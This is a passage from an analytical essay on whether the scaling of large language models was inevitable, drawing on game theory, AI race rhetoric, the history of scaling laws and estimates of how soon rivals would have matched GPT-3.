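3. The companies with the chips attract the researchers, who then work on large models. Hao told The Intercept that most AI researchers now either work for these companies or receive money from them.
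4. Other methods get fewer people and less compute, so they improve slowly.
5. Large models win the comparisons. Investors take this as proof that scaling is the best approach and pay for more of it.

An investor caught in this process would have trouble noticing a mistake. King and Mertens stress that self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signal, because the prediction comes true. The investor would see a correct forecast even if a neglected method would have done better with the same money.

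A company can also join the race just because it believes that its rivals will scale and that customers will prefer the rivals' models, even if it doesn't believe that scaling is the best method. MacKenzie describes the same reasoning among manufacturers, who mechanised because they assumed that other firms would and that any firm that held back would go out of business.

Expected rewards matter because scaling has diminishing returns. Altman wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so going from 10 units of resources to 100 brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 10 but takes ten times the additional resources. MacKenzie suggests that companies keep going because many people think even a slightly better model will capture most of the market, and because some hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to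 general intelligence.

### What belief cannot explain

Scaling also worked, which belief cannot explain. If enough companies expect spending on compute to rise, their expectation can make it rise, but it can't make a larger model predict text better. OpenAI paid for GPT-3 because it believed in scaling, but the prediction error could still have stopped falling at a much smaller model size.

The claim that scaling is the best way to improve AI is harder to judge, since it depends on what other methods would have achieved with similar resources and on what counts as an improvement. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that scaling laws track a chosen measure of performance, which may not match what different groups of people want from a model. A model can improve on average while serving some of them badly. For example, much of the Maltese text online is poor machine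 translation, and the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas told MacKenzie that adding more of it produces a much worse model than careful selection does.

This objection is strongest where quality is a matter of values or where good text is scarce. It is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers, and large models have improved greatly at both. That progress also counts against the idea that scaling was a dead end. Hao told Scientific American in 2025 that roughly 75 percent of long-standing AI researchers not paid by the industry did not think the field was on the way to general intelligence. They may still be right about general intelligence, which has no agreed definition, but models have kept gaining abilities that many sceptics did not expect.

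Developers improved their models by refining training methods as well as by making the models larger. For instance, they had people teach models which answers are good. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a strong language model that it had built with far fewer resources, which supports Hao's point that better algorithms can save compute. But a company that halves the cost of training can either save the money or train a larger model, and companies that want to lead have a strong reason to train the larger model.

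Hao also told The Intercept that the new data centres are "not technically necessary". Whether this is true depends on what they are for. Her favourite alternative is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It needed relatively few chips, and its developers won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold shows that AI can be very valuable without enormous models, so companies could have concentrated on specialised systems. But this doesn't mean they could have built a general assistant, able to write and program as today's models do, with so few chips.

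A constructivist can reply that no other approach received the same money, talent and time, so the success of large models cannot show that they were the best option. The history of neural networks makes this reply plausible. For decades they performed slightly worse than other methods, mostly because they lacked compute, and a sensible observer could have dismissed them. Some neglected method may be in the same position now.

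The same history also shows that a neglected method can recover, since AlexNet was trained in a bedroom and beat better-established rivals. Another method could do the same if its advantage showed at small scale, but not if it needed billions of dollars first, and then nobody would know what they had missed. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that scaling was the best possible route, though it isn't evidence that a better one exists.

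### Whether other people would have decided differently

Hao identifies who made the decisions and why. This shows that people decided, but not that the outcome would have been different if they had decided otherwise. Suppose five companies were able to scale up language models, and each had a 40 percent chance of doing so within a few years. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. Large models would have been very likely even though each company had a real choice.

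The calculation changes if the other four companies would have scaled only after seeing OpenAI succeed, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on OpenAI. This makes Hao's account of DeepMind her most important evidence that the race was not inevitable. DeepMind had the same goal and a rich owner but, as she tells it, had not concluded that it needed to race or to scale. But her account describes DeepMind's approach before OpenAI challenged it, and a lab that saw no need for huge models in 2015 might have changed its mind by 2021 as chips improved. How soon others would have scaled depends on what they were already building.

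## The case that it depends on how strong the competition is

How soon others would have scaled up also depends on how much they would have lost by holding back. A company that would lose most of its customers if it declined to scrape has less of a choice than one that would earn slightly less that year. On a third view of technological change, the size of this loss is the deciding factor. When competition is strong, nearly all rivals adopt whatever gives them an advantage, and events look much as determinists describe them. Institutions and beliefs explain more of what happens when competition is weak, because people can then pursue other aims.

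### Determinism at different scales

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, set out this view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Scholars had mostly used the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. Dafoe uses it for claims that put more weight on technology's tendencies to develop beyond anyone's control and to reshape society. The Mechanize essay strongly emphasizes both tendencies, but a claim can emphasize one much more than the other. For example, a historian might think that engineers could have built the web very differently, but that no newspaper could have escaped its effects once it existed.

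Dafoe argues that determinist and constructivist findings can both be valid, depending mainly on the scale of the study. Pinch and Bijker studied one machine over a few decades and found that people disagreed about what it was for. A scholar who compares continents over centuries sees few of those disagreements and mostly notices that the surviving states all have railways and artillery.

If two groups of firms start out equal in size and one grows 1 percent a year faster because it uses a certain technology, it takes 70 years to become twice as large as the other. If it grows 20 percent a year faster, it takes four. So a slight advantage can decide which group dominates over a century, but over five years only a large one can. Language models went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in under four years, at a handful of companies. With so little time and so few companies, individual decisions should matter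 a good deal unless the competitive pressure was extreme.

### Variation, selection and imitation

Dafoe calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. States and firms have to keep up with their rivals in wealth and military strength, which limits the paths that technology and the societies using it can take. This pressure gives determinism a cause, which the image of a stream running downhill does not. It also implies that the course of technology is less fixed when competition is weaker. The process has three parts, and each can fail.

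Different groups try different things, so a technology is more likely to be tried when there are more groups. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the least cautious one may decide what happens. But different aims are not enough if few groups have the money to act on them, and hardly any of the 72 could have paid for GPT-3. A small number of companies with the same laws and the same investors may all go ahead or all hold back.

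Under selection, groups that adopt an advantageous technology grow, and those that decline it lose money, customers or territory. Selection works slowly on groups with other sources of income. Google earned so much from search advertising that it could probably have survived for years without a large language model. Selection also usually acts on whole companies rather than single practices. People who chose ChatGPT were choosing an interface, a price and a brand as well as a model, so a company that paid for its text could still have won by doing other things better. Laws can also change which practices are profitable. If courts bankrupted every company that copied books without permission, selection would favour those that had obtained it.

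Dafoe allows for this by treating his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also cover constructivist accounts. A society always selects among technologies, but may select by law, taste or belief as well as by wealth and military strength.

The last part is imitation. Groups that fall behind usually copy the leaders long before selection would have eliminated them. For example, after American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the Japanese brought in foreign engineers and built shipyards on foreign models. Secrecy, cost and uncertainty about what to copy all slow imitation down. A company that imitated GPT-3 in 2021 could see that the model was very large and that OpenAI had trained it on web text, but not how well the same model would have done on text that OpenAI had paid for. Imitators also act on forecasts, as MacKenzie's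 manufacturers did when they mechanised because they expected other firms to. Their behaviour then depends on what they believe about their rivals, and the social-shaping view explains that better than any advantage of the machines does.

In the historian Alex Roland's image, discussed by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Roland meant this as an argument against determinism, and he is right that somebody has to decide. Dafoe's mechanism helps explain why so many make the same decision: those who stay outside may fall behind those who go through. Jedlička credits determinism with drawing attention to hard constraints but complains that it neglects people's capacity to act together, including through organised opposition. Opposition matters even in a competitive world, because it can change how hard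 it is to go through the door.

### Two companies that need text

A simple game shows how competition can push companies into an outcome neither wants. Suppose companies A and B each need text to train a model and can either ask permission or scrape. The numbers represent how well each company does overall. They are invented, and only their order matters at first.

| | B asks | B scrapes |
|---|---|---|
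| **A asks** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A scrapes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by scraping. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B asks, and 1 instead of 0 if B scrapes. B faces the same choice, so both scrape and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had asked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a collective action problem. Each company makes a free and sensible decision, yet an observer who knew the numbers could have predicted the result. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, describes safety in similar terms. It suggests that many AI companies would prefer to take about as much risk as is best for society, but competition gives them a reason to invest less in responsible development.

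Now suppose a court or regulator penalizes scraping. Scraping then brings 4 minus the penalty if the other company asks, compared with 3 for asking, and 1 minus the penalty if the other company scrapes, compared with 0 for asking. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes asking the better choice whatever the other company does. A penalty of 0.5 changes neither company's behaviour and leaves each with 0.5 instead of 1. If scrapers have only a one in ten chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed 10 to make asking the better choice.

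The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faces a penalty of 2, A asks and B scrapes, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. A would then lobby hard against the rule, with some justification. People make a similar argument when they complain that copyright law binds American developers but not their foreign rivals.

With a different change to the numbers, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a company that scrapes alone gets only 2, perhaps because writers refuse to deal with it and customers are uneasy, while everything else stays as it was at the start. If B asks, A now prefers to ask, since 3 is more than 2. If B scrapes, A still prefers to scrape, since 1 is more than 0. It is therefore stable for both to ask or for both to scrape. If A thinks B will ask with probability q, asking is worth 3q to A and scraping is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q +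 1. Asking is better when q is above one half, so both companies can choose to ask without a law if each has good reason to believe that the other probably will.

Companies also face this choice more than once. In the original game, suppose each promises to ask as long as the other does, and to scrape in every later round after a single breach. A company that breaks the promise gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to 2d/(1 − d), which is more than 1 whenever d is above a third. Even fairly impatient companies could therefore keep the promise, provided each can tell when the other has broken it.

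The bargain fails if the companies believe that one of them will soon win everything, since a winner has little to fear from later rounds. *To regulate or not* (2019) models such a race. The fastest developer collects a small reward in each round and a much larger prize at the end, while developers who take precautions spend more and move more slowly. In *Racing to the precipice*, a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams skimp on safety to finish first. Adding more teams or more hostility between them can raise the danger, and, surprisingly, so can giving them more information about each other. The strength of the competition therefore depends on how large the participants think the prize is, as well as on how many of them there are.

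How well the prisoner's dilemma fits the history of AI data depends on whether both companies would be better off if both asked for permission. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) has published an anthology against seeing AI as a zero-sum contest, and the prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum either, because the companies' combined payoff is 6 when both ask and 2 when both scrape. But free text may be worth so much that each company would rather everyone scraped than everyone asked. Each would then scrape even without a rival, and could not blame competition for its choice.

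There is some evidence that developers would have used scraped text even without strong competition. Common Crawl copied pages by default although it was not in a race, and others had done the same long before companies competed over language models. Competition is therefore a weak explanation of why developers began to use scraped text. It better explains why they kept using it after writers objected, because a company that stopped would have had to compete with others that had not.

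### Where the talk of a race came from

Talk about rivals can settle the outcome when the payoff for scraping alone is 2, but not when it is 4, because then a company scrapes regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. Jedlička recalls Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A race can likewise start because companies expect one, which is why some researchers have studied the language of racing as a cause in its own right.

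In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. They argued that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They wrote the paper in late 2017, the year governments took up the theme. In July, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in September the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would lead the world. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites both as signs of growing rhetoric about an arms race, but notes that the Chinese plan also referred to a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society".

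American technology companies soon found the theme useful. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a huge project to build general AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors.

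Ó hÉigeartaigh made the strongest version of the criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those who tell the story believe it, and others may exaggerate for gain. Transformer supports him with evidence from China. The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The government has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a state-led project on that scale would require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do want to build general AI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

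These sources are less independent than they look. The writer of the Transformer article has co-written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. The sources also say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public", which leaves open what its leaders are planning. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have voiced the same ambition as Zhipu's. Still, plans and budgets are better evidence of a government's priorities than warnings from companies that hope to sell to it, and China's plans and budgets do not show a state set on reaching superintelligence first.

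Exaggerated talk of an AI race can help start a real one. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that America is racing. Transformer reported that at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained about a new American plan whose opening line announced a race for "global dominance" in AI. The participant said the plan had made life hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it illustrates how talk in one country could weaken the people who favour restraint in the other.

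Supporters of racing usually answer that China would race whatever America did, and *counter considerations on ai arms races* identifies this claim as the common way to justify skipping diplomacy. If racing is China's best move regardless, American restraint gains nothing. But if China's choice depends on what it expects America to do, racing gives up the better outcome, in which both hold back. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that they do not think a race to general AI has started, although some people believe it has. If they are right, there may still be time to change what each side expects of the other.

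The value of winning the race is also uncertain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that people who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. On that assumption, a rival about to lose might go to war first, and a hurried developer might lose control of what it had built. A state that cares most about its survival should subtract these dangers from the value of winning. In terms of the two-company game, the reward for racing alone may be closer to 2 than to 4, and the outcome would then depend on what each side expects the other to do.

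### Rivalry without the rhetoric

The main reply to this criticism is that companies and states were competing whatever anyone called it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy". Laboratories were already bidding for a limited number of skilled researchers, and governments were announcing national goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critical review of ethical guidelines for AI, concluded that a race had long been under way in practice. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The Future of Life Institute quotes Elon Musk on the commercial race: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you."

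This reply is convincing for companies, and critics of the rhetoric mostly accept it. The serious disagreement is about states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes at length the view that the contest between America and China began as a fiction. The same passage says that there is a race to general AI, but that it is mostly American companies racing each other.

OpenAI's founders set out to challenge Google in 2015, as Hao describes, two years before fear of China took hold in Washington. That fear therefore didn't start the race between the companies, but it became important later as a reason to leave them alone. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, according to Transformer, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually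 Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up rules that might slow its own developers because staying ahead matters more. In the two-company game, OpenAI's request amounts to lobbying against the penalty. If the lobbying succeeds, each company can still truthfully say that it would lose by asking permission first.

People partly created the commercial rivalry too. Any market with several able companies will have some competition for staff and customers. But the belief that coming second would be ruinous came from people, including OpenAI's founders, and the same companies would have raced more slowly if they had held more cautious beliefs. By the time ChatGPT had attracted millions of users, rivals were under enough pressure that no single company could have removed it by changing its mind.

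### What each position predicts

The three positions overlap, so some evidence fits more than one of them. If two companies trained similar models in the same year, a determinist would credit the state of the technology, and Dafoe might credit the rivalry between them. Cases are more useful when the technology was equally available but the competition differed, or when rivals under similar pressure followed different rules. Lasting restraint among fierce competitors, with no means of enforcing it, would count against Dafoe's mechanism. An industry that took people's work despite facing little competition would also count against it, at least as the main cause.

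| | Technological determinism | Social shaping | Strength of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Several groups reach large language models soon after chips and data allow it, whoever goes first. | Dates depend on what a few founders and funders believe, and long delays are possible. | Models come sooner when there are more capable rivals and they expect a larger prize. |
| **Data practices** | Developers take any useful text within reach, whatever the local customs. | Practices differ between fields and countries because their norms and institutions differ. | Developers ask when asking costs them little or when a penalty falls on their rivals too. |
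| **Other technologies** | Societies give up only those that have good substitutes or bring slow gains. | Organised groups can stop or redirect even very useful technologies. | Restraint lasts where rivals gain little by breaking it or can catch each other doing so. |
| **Individual restraint** | Somebody else soon does the same thing. | One person or company can change the outcome, especially early on. | It changes little when rivals are close behind, and more when they are few or waiting to see what happens. |
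| **Law** | Law delays a technology or moves it elsewhere. | Law helps decide which technologies people build and in what form. | Law works if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it and reaches every serious rival. |

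## Would someone else have scaled language models at about the same time?

The three positions disagree most plainly about timing, and for language models enough time has passed to check them. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Companies in several countries have since trained models far beyond it, so others were clearly able to scale up. The remaining question is how long they would have taken if OpenAI had not gone first. The answer depends on how many researchers already had the idea and on what OpenAI's rivals were building in 2019 and 2020.

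### Betting on data, 1972 to 2009

IBM set up a speech recognition group early in 1972. Its management thought the work would need linguists, Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. Jelinek led the group and relied on statistics instead. His engineers used recordings and text to estimate how likely one word was to follow the last few, then used the probabilities to choose between words that sounded alike. GPT-3 also estimates the probability of the next word, but it uses a neural network, while IBM mostly counted word sequences. The statistical approach won in speech recognition. Moore writes in *There's No Data Like More Data (But When Will Enough Be Enough?)* that systems trained on large collections of speech "readily outperform" those built on phonetics or linguistics.

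Researchers who worked on written language took longer to persuade. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Fernando Pereira describes a workshop where Jelinek pressed them to rely on data too. Pereira had begun to explore the idea but was "not fully convinced".

Banko and Brill wanted a better grammar checker at Microsoft. Rather than start with new algorithms, they gave existing ones much more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001). The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples, because edited text nearly always contains the right word. They trained four simple methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in text.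 Banko and Brill suggested that the field should put less effort into comparing learning techniques and more into building larger collections of text. Others soon tested the claim and found limits. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* reports that even a billion words did not give stable estimates of how common some words are.

By 2009 Pereira had changed his mind. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, he, Halevy and Norvig told their colleagues to "follow the data". All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web pages, including their spelling mistakes. They wrote that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less, and they recommended methods that learn from unlabelled text.

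Halevy and colleagues had something quite different from GPT-3 in mind, though. The translation systems they praised were mostly huge tables of memorised phrases. They thought a billion or so examples would cover what many tasks need, and they distrusted abstract representations that a computer invents for itself, which are what a neural network learns. So Google believed in web-scale data eleven years before GPT-3, but did not yet believe that ever larger networks would keep making better use of it.

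### The curves at Baidu and OpenAI

The Chinese company Baidu produced the first broad measurements of how neural networks improve with scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they took random portions of a data set, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the size of network that did best on each portion. The work used some fifty years of graphics-chip time. In all four fields the error followed a power law:

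ε(m) = α · m^β

Here ε is the error, m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. For models that predict whole words, β was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the error by about 4.5 percent. Two quite different network designs gave almost the same exponent, and better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that because new designs depend on "unreliable epiphany", a developer who wants dependable progress should also enlarge the data and the compute. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) built on Baidu's results to predict how error changes with the size of the network.

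OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020 was therefore one of several. It covered only language, but more thoroughly than the others. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted power laws for parameters (L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076), data (L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095) and compute (L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050). In a power law, multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same factor, so the results form a straight line on logarithmic scales.

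Kaplan and colleagues put N₀ at about 8.8 × 10¹³. With that value, the law for parameters predicts a loss of about 2.30 for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and about 1.60 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so a loss of 2.30 means that this probability is typically e^−2.30, or 10 percent, and a loss of 1.60 means 20 percent. Anyone who trusted the law could therefore expect a model 117 times as large as GPT-2 to give the right token about twice the probability, provided it had enough text.

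The paper also made scaling look simple. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only about 3 percent, so developers did not need to invent a new shape. For ten times the compute, it recommended making the model about five times larger and training it on about twice the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models as large as GPT-3. DeepMind's researchers found in 2022 that data should grow about as fast as the model, so at least GPT-3's proportions were partly the result of an early mistake. By then developers were using such curves for planning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute.

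Baidu's and OpenAI's results were not fully independent, though they look like a multiple discovery. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had worked at Baidu on a speech recogniser. Hestness and colleagues note that its errors also fell as a power law with more data. Amodei later joined OpenAI and co-wrote its scaling-law paper.

Baidu's example also shows that a company can find the scaling curve and not act on it. Baidu published its curve in December 2017, more than two years before OpenAI did, but did not announce a language model comparable to GPT-3 until the end of 2021.

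### Why nothing like GPT-2 appeared in 2005

The blogger dynomight asks why language models took so long to arrive. Training GPT-2 took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By November 2005, BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it could have trained GPT-2 in about 41 days. The estimates of GPT-2's compute that dynomight collected give training times ranging from 8 to 103 days.

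Nobody had yet invented the transformer or many of the other techniques that GPT-2 used, and the laboratory wanted its machine for nuclear weapons research. dynomight suggests that nobody had invented the techniques, or built such a machine for language, because nobody knew what they would make possible. Similarly, the Romans never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to think it held anything. If they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island there, they might well have learned to build better ships. And if people had known in 2005 that 10²¹ operations and a large amount of text would yield a useful text generator, they would probably have built one before 2018.

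Google, at least, had plenty of text, although a reader of the blog doubted that anyone had enough in 2005. Google's 2006 counts were based on a trillion words, about 150 times as many as GPT-2's training text contained. That text was 40 gigabytes, or roughly 7 billion words if it had the same ratio of bytes to words as the similar collection that Kaplan and colleagues used.

Scaling language models may not have required the transformer either. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern argues that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would probably have worked too, at greater cost. Kaplan and colleagues found that recurrent networks did as well as transformers on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later words. This only partly supports Gwern's view, because much of a model's usefulness comes from using long passages well.

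However, 41 days is the time for one successful run, at the machine's full speed, by people who already know what to do. Nobody knew that in 2005, and learning it takes many failed runs. dynomight largely accepts this, and contrasts language models with the Moon landing. In 1961 engineers understood the physics and knew what success would look like. Language researchers in 2000 did not know how to improve their models, what it would cost or how good the models could get. Cheaper compute let more of them experiment, and promising results attracted people and money, which paid for more compute.

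So the idea came late compared with the largest computer in the world, but not obviously late compared with the computers that researchers could afford to use for experiments that might fail. This supports the determinist's claim that falling prices set the approximate date. But a rich funder with an unusual conviction could still have moved that date several years earlier.

### What Google and DeepMind were doing

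By 2020, the compute for a model like GPT-3 cost between $1 million and $10 million, which any large technology company could afford. In Gwern's view, most of them lacked belief in scaling. Google Brain, Google's main AI research group at the time, and DeepMind had the chips, budgets and staff, but Gwern writes that "they lack a vision". Google Brain wanted research that could soon improve a product. DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece, somewhat as evolution built the brain, and to enlarge each piece only once it worked. OpenAI could not beat them at their own approach, so it bet its money on scaling, which they doubted. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that the ideas already existed and that, once researchers had the data and compute, the missing piece was "conviction".

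Gwern was judging the laboratories from outside, by what they published and what researchers wrote on Twitter. Some of the laboratories' publications suggest that they were closer to GPT-3 than he thought. The largest of Google's T5 models, from October 2019, had 11 billion parameters, over seven times as many as GPT-2. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations to train, over a third of GPT-3's total. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's range, going from Meena's level to GPT-3's takes about eight months. But Google had used that compute to train a small model, with 2.6 billion parameters, that did nothing but chat. Google was willing to pay for the compute but had not yet decided to use it to train a much larger model.

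DeepMind had started as well. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities that colleagues began scaling up language models for safety research soon after he arrived in October 2019. Irving had come from OpenAI, so he too may have brought the idea with him.

Gwern also thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. Yet within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Google had trained PaLM, with 540 billion. If the rivals' disbelief was real, one demonstration was enough to end it. It is harder to say how long it would have lasted without GPT-3.

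### Cottier's estimates

Cottier tried to put numbers on this in 2022. He made case studies of nine large language models, extrapolated trends in training compute, and questioned people who had worked on such models. His first estimate is that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than one would have expected just before its release, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. It is a weighted average of three figures:

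- 25 months, with a weight of 0.3. This comes from extending five different trend lines for the compute of earlier models, which reach GPT-3's level anywhere from 9 to 75 months after its actual release.
- 2 months, with a weight of 0.5. Models with ten times the compute of the trend line were fairly common, so Cottier looked for the date when the line reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute.
- 12 months, with a weight of 0.2. This was the off-hand opinion of one researcher who had trained large language models.

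The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. Cottier chose the weights by judgement, and they strongly affect the estimate. The average trend alone would give 25 months and the second method alone would give 2, both outside his interval. He acknowledges that the interval should probably be wider.

His second estimate, which matters more here, is that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have taken about six months longer to reach a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and lowered the figure, partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018 and partly because of what people told him. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and said somebody else would inevitably have reached its scale, though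 she could not guess when. Irving said GPT-3 gave DeepMind "an organizational push". The researcher behind the 12-month figure thought it had moved other laboratories forward by about a year. Cottier concedes that he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had planned, so six months is an informed guess that rests heavily on remarks from three people.

Firmer evidence is that no company announced a model comparable to GPT-3 for a year, until the South Korean company Naver presented HyperClova in 2021. A year is more than enough time to build one. Meta later needed only 78 days for OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, although it had GPT-3's example and better software to work with. If a rival had been a month or two behind in May 2020, it would probably have announced something that year.

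But companies can announce a model long after training it. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. Cottier uses six months both for how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google and for how long the world would otherwise have waited for a similar model, and those two uses are hard to reconcile with Gopher's training dates. If GPT-3 brought Gopher forward by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished it around June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. That could be too long, since DeepMind might have had a smaller but comparable model sooner, or another company might have been quicker. But 13 months is well within Cottier's interval, and a wait of about a year seems at least as plausible as one of six months.

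Few other organisations could have scaled language models at about the same time. Cottier found that the main obstacle for those who tried to follow OpenAI was access to compute, followed by a shortage of engineers. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, never got enough chips. The timing therefore depended on the plans of a handful of research managers.

### What a delay of months amounts to

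If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a delay of t months reduces the compute used to train the largest models at any given time by a factor of 4.5^(t/12). The last column below shows the effect on loss, using the compute exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Delay | Compute is lower by a factor of | Loss is higher by about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1% |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 4% |
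| 13 months | 5.1 | 8% |
| 18 months | 9.5 | 12% |

For comparison, the scaling law for parameters predicts that GPT-2's loss is about 44 percent higher than GPT-3's. Even an 18-month delay would therefore make much less difference than that. The delay would still matter to companies that expect a slightly better model to win most of the market.

These figures assume that every later model would have slipped by the same amount. A delay of 6 to 18 months would then have moved ChatGPT's release to between May 2023 and May 2024. But the delay might have shrunk, because chips would have kept improving in the meantime and a company that came late to the idea could have gone straight to a larger model, much as OpenAI jumped ahead of the trend in 2020. Lawmakers also might not have used the extra months, since hardly anyone outside the field knew before GPT-3 that there was something to prepare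 for.

### What would probably have happened anyway

Someone else would probably have built large language models within a few years. Researchers had argued for more data since the 1970s, Baidu had measured scaling curves by 2017, Google was already paying for the compute, and DeepMind had begun work. Even the latest date in Cottier's interval for another GPT-3 is November 2021. By May 2022, companies in the United States, Britain, South Korea, Israel and China had trained nine more models of its class. Most of these projects probably began after GPT-3 came out, so they don't count as nine independent discoveries, but they show how many companies could scale once they wanted to.

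The date could have differed by perhaps a year, and Google, DeepMind or Microsoft could have gone first. Which company led would have affected how the models were commercialized. OpenAI had no parent company with Google's income. As Gwern points out, it had to change its corporate structure to raise the money for scaling, and it soon offered outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online service. DeepMind could rely on Google for funding. Google Brain might have first used a very large model in Google Translate, where few users would have known it was there.

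A different leader might also have been more open or more secretive. OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 but didn't release the trained parameters. Google had let anyone download T5's, whereas DeepMind told the public nothing about Gopher for a year. These choices affected how quickly others followed. dynomight argues that a demonstration spurs rivals more than technical details do, because it proves there is something valuable to pursue. The reception of GPT-3 supports this. The paper attracted little attention when it came out on 28 May 2020. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak until 11 July, then reached the peak within about two weeks, as early users of OpenAI's service posted examples of the model writing working computer code. If the first such model had gone into Google Translate, rivals would have had the same chips and scaling curves but much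 less reason to hurry.

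## Did scaling require data taken without permission?

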